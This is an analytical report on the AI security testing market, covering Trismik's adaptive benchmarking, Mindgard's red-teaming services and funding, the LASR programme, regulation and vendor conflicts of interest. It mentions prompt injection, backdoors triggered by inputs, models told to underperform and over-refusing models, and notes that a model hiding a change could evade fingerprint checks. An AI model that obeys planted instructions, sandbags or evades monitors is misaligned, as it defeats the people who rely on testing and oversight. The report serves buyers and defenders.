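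This approach would suit the bank whose chatbot can open every customer's account. Trent AI's software is meant to detect when an automated process can reach a sensitive database that it does not need. It could find this mistake by examining permissions, without tricking the chatbot into revealing anyone's statement, even if the model had refused every attack so far. But examining permissions would not show how often the model follows a planted instruction, so the bank would have reason to buy both kinds of test.

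Trent AI claims to spot threats better than security products designed for conventional software. SiliconANGLE repeats the claim but cites no test to support it. LocalGlobe and Cambridge Innovation Capital led Trent AI's seed round of US$13m, slightly more than Mindgard had raised in its first two announced rounds combined.

### Trismik: a shorter exam for language models

Trismik grew out of Nigel Collier's laboratory at the University of Cambridge, which studies how AI understands language. Cambridge Enterprise, which commercialises the university's research, began supporting the idea in 2022, awarded it £97,000 in 2024 and signed a licence with the company in May 2025, as it describes in *Helping AI engineers evaluate generative models up to 180x faster*. Collier is chief scientist and Rebekka Mikkola, who had founded companies before, is chief executive. Investors led by Twinpath Ventures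 later put in £2.2m, according to the University of Cambridge.

The software described in Trismik's notes for programmers measures AI models rather than attacking them, although the company describes itself there as offering "adversarial testing", a term that suggests red-teaming. The software estimates how a model would score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, without asking them all. Benchmarks can have thousands of questions, and many reveal almost nothing because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong.

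Examiners of people solved this problem with item response theory, which estimates the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly 50%.

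The amount a question reveals about ability, called its information, is *a*²P(1 − P). This is greatest when the result is hardest to predict. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.25, about what Trismik tells users to expect, requires a total of 16. The table shows how many questions that would take for a model with θ = 1, if every question had *a* = 1.5:

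| Difficulty (*b*) | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.56 | 29 |
| 0 | 82% | 0.34 | 48 |
| −2 | 99% | 0.024 | about 650 |

An adaptive test uses this. It starts with a guess at the model's ability, asks the question that gives the most information at that level, revises the guess after the answer, and repeats until the standard error is small enough. Trismik's tests usually take between 60 and 150 questions. The model gets about half of them right however good it is, because the software keeps choosing questions matched to its estimated ability. The test result is therefore the ability estimate, θ, rather than the number of correct answers.

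Trismik's published research uses a simpler version of the formula. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) give every question in a dataset the same value of *a*, so the software chooses questions by difficulty alone. They first discard questions that weaker models tend to answer better than stronger ones. They also extend the method to answers that earn partial credit, such as translations and summaries. The expected score, μ, replaces P, and actual scores have variance *k*μ(1 − μ), where *k* = 1/*a*². The most informative question is still the one on which the model is expected to score about half.

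### What the saving rests on

Balkır and colleagues tested the method on 21 models and five datasets. They scored some of the datasets in more than one way, which made nine comparisons. They repeatedly set aside four models, used the other 17 to work out how hard each question was, and tried to rank the four with about 2% of the questions. They measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models comes out in the same order as in the full test, 0 if the order is no better than chance and −1 if it is reversed. In a further test, they set aside three models from families they had not used to work out question difficulty.

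| How the questions were chosen | Average τ, main test | Average τ, unfamiliar families |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptively | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| The same informative questions for every model | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| At random | 0.62 | 0.58 |

A τ of 0.75 means about seven pairs in eight were in the right order. In the main test, a fixed set of well-chosen questions did almost as well as the adaptive test, and each method won four of the nine comparisons. The adaptive test was more useful with unfamiliar models. On one dataset, the fixed set ranked the unfamiliar models in roughly reverse order, and the tester would have had no warning of the error.

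Balkır and colleagues also report 99% accuracy, but only for pairs that the method was confident about. It declared 51% of pairs tied, whereas the full test found ties in 26%. This caution is reasonable after so few questions, but a customer comparing two similar models may often not learn which is better.

The saving also leaves out the work of preparing the test, which involves running many models on every question to find out how hard each question is. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the saving outweighs this work only after about 70 further evaluations. A popular public benchmark could easily reach that number, but a bank comparing three models on its own customers' questions would not.

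Trismik's newest product, QuickCompare, is for customers with their own data. It launched on 26 April 2026, according to hunted.space's *QuickCompare by Trismik*. Customers upload examples of the work they want done and compare the quality, cost and speed of more than 50 models. In their replies to users on Product Hunt's *QuickCompare by Trismik*, the founders present it as a way to choose a model for a particular job and do not mention adaptive testing. The product could be useful without adaptive testing, but the research results provide little evidence of how well QuickCompare works.

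The claim that Trismik is "up to 180x faster" is harder to trace. In Cambridge Enterprise's one example, testing a small Llama model on the benchmark MMLU Pro took 26 seconds instead of more than 25 minutes, which is about 58 times faster. Cambridge Enterprise says the saving would be far greater on larger models, which may be where the 180 comes from, but gives no measurement. Trismik claims "up to 95% faster" in its software notes, which would mean about 20 times faster if it refers to the time taken. In Cambridge Enterprise's *Cambridge scientists apply psychometric methods to solve AI's evaluation crisis*, the test needs 8.5% of the questions, about a twelfth, and produces nearly the same ranking as the full test on four of five datasets.

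These figures can all be true, because the saving depends on the length of the original benchmark. A 100-question adaptive test is 180 times shorter than an 18,000-question benchmark, but only about eight times shorter than TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. A buyer should ask about the saving on the benchmark they plan to use.

Other researchers have also greatly reduced the number of questions needed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports a reduction of up to 90%. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, and found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several benchmarks. The basic idea therefore has support from outside the company, though this also means competitors can use it.

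Methods designed for testing people may not suit AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often differ from human test data. One difference is the number of test-takers. A large public exam can have thousands, while Balkır and colleagues had 17 models with which to set the difficulties. They ran each model at four settings to get 68 sets of answers, but four sets from one model are much more alike than sets from four different models.

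### Why an average cannot replace a search

Even a perfect estimate of θ would not tell the bank whether its chatbot is secure. Two chatbots facing the same 100 attacks can both have an average attack success rate of 1%, even if every attack works 1% of the time against the first, while a single attack always works against the second and the other 99 never do. A criminal who tries each attack once has about a 63% chance of getting into the first chatbot, but is certain to get into the second and can then do it again at will. The second is also much easier to repair if a tester finds the attack that works.

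Adaptive testing is poorly suited to finding that attack. It saves time by skipping questions that a model will almost certainly pass, but one of those questions may reveal a rare, disastrous failure. It also relies on other models' results on the same questions, so it cannot test for a mistake specific to the bank's own tools or instructions. A red-teamer instead keeps working on anything that looks like a way in.

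The two approaches can be combined to some extent. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* treats attacks as exam questions, where resisting an attack counts as a correct answer and stronger attacks are harder questions. A tester with a large bank of attacks could choose each one based on how the model handled the last. This would be a quick way to compare how well models generally resist known attacks, but it would still only estimate typical resistance. The chapter treats this resistance as a separate trait from ordinary accuracy, which fits AISI's finding that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

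It also warns that a model that refuses everything would look very secure, so a test should include harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on benchmarks of harmful requests, which reward refusal, tended to do badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests, so averaging the two would partly cancel out both results. Three separate traits, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models, so a bank would learn more from a score for each trait than from a single score.

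Measurement can also help red-teamers decide when to test again. A supplier may change a rented model without telling the bank, and earlier attack results may no longer apply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a way to detect such changes by comparing a model's answers with a "fingerprint" of its past ones. The method detected between 94% and 97% of the cases tested, which included swapped models and models told to underperform. These were simple cases, and a model trained to hide a change would probably be harder to detect. Still, the bank could use a short daily check of this kind to decide when it needs a new round of attacks.

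### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government also supports this market through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which it announced in 2024. LASR is a partnership whose members include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the NCSC, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and the innovation company Plexal. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* puts the government's initial funding at £8.22m, less than Mindgard had raised from investors by the end of 2024. Some of this money supports research, including a first group of ten doctoral students at Oxford, and the government expects industry to add further funding.

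LASR mainly offers small companies introductions. It took applications for its first programme, Validate, until February 2025 and chose six companies (LASR, 2024). It put them in touch with researchers, public bodies and businesses that already use AI where mistakes have serious consequences, so that the companies could learn what such customers needed and adjust their products. The programme's description mentions no grant.

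Most of the six protect or run AI systems rather than attack them. Fendr, for example, monitors the data people give AI tools, and Syncrosis tries to block prompt injections and poisoned queries. Aeris-UK comes closer to testing, with a simulation tool that looks for vulnerabilities and estimates their risk.

A later programme concentrated on the AI supply chain, meaning the models, data and software that organisations get from others. A model from an outside supplier might contain a back door that stays inactive until a particular input triggers it. The government and the American technology company Cisco sponsored this group of companies, and Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names three of them. Tikos Technologies examines activity inside a model to find vulnerabilities, and Secure Agentics monitors agents and steps in when they misbehave. Mind Foundry analyses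 sensor data for defence and national security, and is the only one of the nine companies in the two programmes that LASR or Plexal describes as a university spin-out.

Introductions may help a company like CybPass more than a small grant would, because it already has a product and needs someone to pay for a trial. A security start-up struggles to prove itself until a customer lets it test a real system, and banks and defence contractors are reluctant to give an unknown company that access. An introduction through GCHQ's partners could make them less reluctant. LASR and Plexal do not report in their descriptions whether any of the nine companies won a contract this way.

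## 2025 to 2026: new management, a US$30m round and what buyers pay for

Tom Axbey, who led the software company CloudHealth until VMware bought it, joined Mindgard's board in April 2025. Aaron Portnoy became head of research and innovation in July, SecurityBrief UK reported. He had run the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for previously unknown software flaws. Mindgard credits him with designing and judging the first six Pwn2Own contests, where hackers win prizes for demonstrating such flaws.

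On 7 October, Mindgard (2025) announced that James Brear, previously head of the security automation company Swimlane, had taken over as chief executive. It also announced a US headquarters in Boston and the hiring of Rich Smith, another specialist in attacking software. Garraghan became chief science officer, to concentrate on long-term research. Mindgard has since made Portnoy chief product officer and Smith vice-president of research, so people from offensive security now run both the product and much of the research behind it.

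Mindgard's published work has moved in the same direction. The 2025 study of guardrails was still a joint paper with Lancaster researchers, but the company's most prominent work since then has been reports of flaws in particular products, such as Portnoy's post on Cursor in July 2026. Mindgard also hired Jim Nightingale, already known for research posts, to work on red-teaming. Flaw reports help a product's maker and users immediately, but a paper like PINCH, which compares many targets under the same conditions, is more useful for learning how common a weakness is.

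This does not mean that Lancaster is publishing less. Garraghan is still a professor there, and doctoral students need papers whatever the company does. Mindgard's *Dr. Peter Garraghan* credits him with more than 60 papers, but a career total doesn't show how quickly he has published since 2025. The company's spending plans are better evidence of a change in priorities. In 2024 it planned to spend part of its new funding on research and development, whereas in August 2026 it listed product, engineering, sales and marketing.

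### The August 2026 round

Mindgard announced on 12 August 2026 that it had raised US$30m in a Series A, usually a company's first large round after its seed funding. Album VC led the round, joined by Karma Ventures and four existing investors: .406 Ventures, Atlantic Bridge, IQ Capital and Lakestar. Willowtree Investments, which took part in 2024, is not listed. The new funding is about two and a half times the amount Mindgard raised in its two earlier announced rounds combined. Lancaster University gives the amount as £22.2m and ranks it among the largest Series A investments in a British cybersecurity company.

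Endole lists one charge registered against Mindgard in January 2025 and two more in October. A charge gives a lender a claim on a company's assets, so Mindgard had probably arranged to borrow money as well as sell shares.

Other companies in the field raised the same amount at about the same time. Geordie AI, which helps businesses keep track of their AI agents, raised US$30m (Kahn, 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be 'air traffic control'*). One of its founders, Benji Weber, is very probably the engineer of that name who joined Mindgard in 2024 (SecurityBrief UK, 2024, *Major coup for Mindgard with new VP from cybersecurity unicorn Snyk*). Lasso Security, which sells guardrails and red-teaming, announced a US$30m round in September, according to the Agent Security Index, a directory of tools for protecting agents. With three such rounds in little more than three months, Mindgard's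 reflects investors' enthusiasm for AI security at least as much as anything particular to the company.

IQ Capital has published conflicting information about whether it is still an investor in Mindgard. Its portfolio page marks the company as "exited", which normally means the investor has sold its shares. But on 13 August 2026 it reprinted on its news page the announcement that names it as an existing investor taking part in the round. The portfolio page still lists Garraghan as chief executive, so that part has not been updated since the change of leadership. Endole's copy of the filings shows that IQ Capital's nominee company was still a director in December 2025.

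CorpSignals, another site that summarises filings, listed only four directors in May 2026, all individuals. IQ Capital's nominee may have left the board by then, or the site may omit directors that are companies. Even if the nominee left, IQ Capital could have kept its shares. IQ Capital almost certainly took part in the round, and the "exited" label is probably a mistake, although it could refer to a sale by one of the firm's funds while another kept or bought shares. The list of shareholders after the round would show whether the firm still held a stake.

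### What a buyer can purchase

The bank has to know which AI systems it has before it can test them. Employees may have connected an agent to customer records without asking anyone, a practice the industry calls shadow AI. Mindgard's *AI Discovery & Recon* offers an inventory of a customer's AI components and the tools they can call. CrowdStrike, which sells a similar service, says one customer had counted 150 agents when it had more than 500. Another had approved no agent development but had over 70 agents running. CrowdStrike had an incentive to choose striking examples, but even a much smaller undercount would leave the bank with untested agents. Mindgard describes its search as covering AI within a customer's products, so a buyer should check whether it would also find a tool that an employee had installed on a laptop.

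The reconnaissance and automated attacks described earlier follow discovery. Customers pay for the platform by subscription, and Gartner's *Mindgard Platform* notes that prices are generally available only on request.

A customer can also hire Mindgard's researchers. Mindgard's *AI Red Teaming Services* describes a project of four to six weeks for a single application:

1. In the first week, the two sides agree what to test, which attackers to imitate and how to protect live systems.
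2. The researchers map the application's data, tools and permissions in a threat model, which the customer keeps.
3. For two to three weeks they attack by hand while the platform runs its automated attacks.
4. They present the findings in order of severity, with transcripts that the customer's engineers can replay.
5. They check the repairs and add the successful attacks to the platform, which repeats them whenever the model or its instructions change.

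The customer also learns whether each guardrail or monitoring system detected, blocked or missed an attack. Most projects do not require access to the model's weights or the source code. The price depends on the number of systems, the kinds of attacker and whether the customer wants a retest.

This service helps to show how much Mindgard's software can do without a specialist, which the company's flaw reports left unclear. On its home page Mindgard calls the platform an autonomous red-teamer that starts work "with a single click". When selling its researchers' services, it says the platform catches known problems, while people find attacks that nobody has written a test for and combine the platform's findings into complete routes into a system. Both descriptions are sales copy, but the second is closer to what Microsoft's team and the Crucible data suggest. A bank that buys only the subscription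 should therefore expect less than the Cursor and Antigravity disclosures might lead it to hope. Mindgard's *AI Security Expert* is an option between the two, in which a specialist assesses the customer's defences and trains its staff to attack their own systems.

Finally, Mindgard sells live protection. Its *AI Threat Detection & Response* describes software that watches a running AI system and responds automatically to malicious behaviour, using what the company learned from testing. This is similar to how Lancaster University described the product when Mindgard raised its seed money in 2023, as a platform for "threat analysis, detection, and response". The company began to present itself mainly as a tester only later.

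Live protection carries a risk that a test does not, because it handles real customers' messages. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026), the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers of such products to ask where the software inspects traffic, which data leave the organisation and what happens to the application if the supplier's service fails. The bank's chatbot might then stop answering or carry on without protection, and the bank should decide in advance which it prefers.

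### One company selling the test and the remedy

A company that sells both testing and protection makes more money when a test finds something its other product can block. It may recommend a guardrail where a cheaper change would do more good. For example, it could charge the bank a monthly fee to filter the chatbot that can open every customer's account, when the bank only needs to restrict the chatbot's access. Mindgard sells guardrails itself, but rightly warns that they "do not remove the underlying attack path".

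The conflict is worse at the retest, because Mindgard is then assessing its own work. The result can mislead even if the company doesn't cheat. Suppose the retest has 100 attacks, and Mindgard used 90 of them to tune the bank's protection. If the protection blocks all 90 and half of the ten new ones, it scores 95%, though it would stop only about half of new attacks. Mindgard also uses its own judge, whose error rates are unpublished, to decide which replies count as failures.

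There are still good arguments for buying both from one supplier. Engineers may need weeks to redesign how a chatbot uses its tools, and a filter written from the successful attack can reduce the danger in the meantime. Attacks seen in live traffic can become new tests. If the bank used two suppliers, someone would have to pass the details of each working attack from one to the other, which takes time and means one more company knows how to attack the bank. A small security team may also not find time to manage a second contract.

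Mindgard's *Testing Which AI Defenses Actually Work* (2026) describes an unnamed technology services company that used Mindgard to compare models, system prompts and guardrails. Mindgard tested the models alone, then added the other layers to see what each contributed, and the customer chose the best combination for its budget. This sensible design can save a customer from paying for a filter that does little. But Mindgard does not name the guardrails, so readers cannot tell whether its own was among them or how it performed.

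The bank could get most of the benefits of a single supplier and still limit the conflict by setting the pass mark before the test, keeping the transcripts, and paying a different company to retest once a year with attacks that Mindgard has not seen. It should also send ordinary customers' questions through the guardrail, because if it blocks too many of them, customers will get annoyed and somebody will switch it off.

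### Five anonymous customers and four reviews

Mindgard claims that many "Fortune 2000" companies use its product, in financial services, pharmaceuticals, gaming, digital services, semiconductors and healthcare. *Forbes* publishes the well-known list of 2,000 companies, while *Fortune* is known for its lists of 500 and 1,000. On its timeline for 2026, Mindgard more modestly mentions "Fortune 500 design partners". A design partner is usually an early customer that helps shape a product, sometimes at a discount or for free, so the phrase does not show how many large companies pay full price.

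The company's case studies do not name its customers. Besides the technology services company, they describe an American insurance brokerage, a chipmaker, a biopharmaceutical company and an international development and financial institution. Security customers often ask for anonymity because naming their supplier could help an attacker, but this means outsiders cannot check the case studies with the customers.

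The insurance brokerage is the most specific case. Mindgard's *Protecting Enterprise-Scale AI Systems with Continuous, Attacker-Aligned Testing* (2026) reports that the company tested nine models in use, and that work which had taken weeks now took hours. The brokerage also bought live protection. The time saving may well be real, but the claim that the brokerage reduced its risk is only a testimonial, because Mindgard does not report how many attacks succeeded before and after the repairs, or whether the faster tests found as much as the manual ones.

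The chipmaker's case shows more clearly what commercial buyers want. Its security team had received many reports about harmless breaches of content rules, which Mindgard's *Demonstrating Real AI Security Impact in a Global Semiconductor Manufacturing Enterprise* (2026) calls "low-signal safety findings". The team wanted to know about attacks that could expose the chipmaker's designs or misuse its internal tools. This is a reasonable way for a chipmaker to spend its money, but it fits poorly with Mindgard's publicity, because Mindgard counts safety failures in its total of vulnerabilities.

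John Swanson of Zed is the best-known outsider to praise Mindgard by name. In Mindgard's March 2026 announcement, he thanks the company for reports that his team could act on quickly. This is good evidence of the researchers' skill, but Zed received the reports through coordinated disclosure, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Zed was a paying customer.

Independent reviews are scarce. Gartner, a research company that collects ratings from software users, had four reviews of Mindgard by June 2026, averaging 3.5 out of 5. One more five-star review would have raised that to 3.8. Three rival products averaged between 4.2 and 4.4, with 13 to 26 reviews each. All four of Mindgard's reviewers are anonymous, and one praises its protection against malware and ransomware, which is not what the product is for. Others mention a difficult set-up, a learning curve and limited coverage of models.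 *Mindgard Reviews & Product Details*, a page on the review site G2, had no reviews in February 2026, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has no examples of Mindgard's use.

None of this shows that the product works badly. Mindgard offers customers retests, so it must have many of the results. Without naming anyone, it could publish the share of fixes that held, the number of attempts behind each result, and how often a flaw came back after the customer changed its model. An outside tester's results on the same systems would be even better evidence.

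### Why organisations buy

In its 2025 announcement of Brear's appointment, Mindgard cited a 451 Research survey in which four out of five enterprises had either adopted security for generative AI or planned to. The figure covers far more than red-teaming, but it suggests that sellers no longer have to persuade most large companies that the problem exists.

Publicised flaws give buyers a more immediate reason to pay for testing. One of Cursor's customers paused its use of the product over such news. A company in that position wants to know whether its other AI tools have similar faults, and its own customers may too. The technology services company went to Mindgard partly because its clients increasingly asked how they could know their AI systems were secure. Large organisations commonly ask suppliers such questions in procurement questionnaires, and a supplier with a recent test report can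 answer more easily. The report may be accepted even if the test was weak, so a buyer should ask to see the scope and the number of attempts as well as the result.

The British government puts mild pressure on developers through its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which DSIT published in January 2025. Under the code, developers should test AI systems before release, and it recommends independent testers with relevant skills. A company that also supplies the guardrail under test is less independent.

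The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it requires less of most buyers than the marketing might suggest. Mindgard tells customers that red-teaming is "now a named obligation" and cites Article 55, which requires adversarial testing. Mindgard also states that the article applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the few developers of the most capable models. A bank that rents one of these models for its chatbot would not normally be covered.

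The Act's duties for high-risk systems matter more to ordinary companies. They include resistance to attack, and they would cover a model that the bank uses to decide who gets a loan, though probably not a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. But the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had moved the dates to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A bank can therefore put off this spending for more than a year, unless its customers or auditors ask for evidence sooner. Mindgard announced its round 16 days after the amendment took effect, so its investors were evidently willing to wait or expected companies to buy for other reasons.

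### Rivals with new owners

Many of Mindgard's competitors now belong to larger companies. In November 2026 the Agent Security Index counted 102 tools, of which 28 had been bought or had a parent company. Check Point owns Lakera and sells Lakera's main product as Check Point AI Guardrails. SentinelOne owns Prompt Security, and F5 owns CalypsoAI. Zeltser gives a lower figure for a catalogue he helped to build, saying that buyers have absorbed more than one in ten of its products. The two lists cover different products, and the index also counts tools that simply have a parent company.

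An acquisition can improve a tester, because the new owner can pay for more researchers and offer the product to thousands of existing customers. A tester with a secure income also has less need to attract attention with alarming disclosures. But the owner usually has other products and can use the tester's reports to sell them. F5, for example, publishes rankings of how well AI models resist attack and also sells guardrails for those models. The rankings may be fair, but F5 benefits whenever a reader concludes that a model needs extra protection. The conflict would be more direct if an AI developer bought a tester, because the tester would have to judge both its owner's models and competitors' models.

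The new owner may also lose interest in what it bought. LLM Guard, a free guardrail tool, has a parent company, according to the index. Its developers stopped maintaining it in July 2026, so its users must now maintain the code themselves or switch to another tool.

Mindgard has no parent company, so it can still examine any maker's product without embarrassing an owner. That may not last, because venture capital investors make their money when a company is sold or floated on a stock market. Several of Mindgard's leaders have been through company sales. Brear ran two companies that were later sold, VMware bought Axbey's CloudHealth, and IBM bought Randori, where Portnoy had set up the security research programme.

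Zeltser advises customers to ask about a change of ownership before they sign. In a red-teaming contract, the bank's test records need particular attention because they contain working attacks on its systems, including some on flaws it may not have fixed yet, and they could pass to a new owner. The bank could require Mindgard to tell it about a sale, return or delete the records on request, and let it end the contract without penalty if the new owner also supplies the model or guardrails under test.
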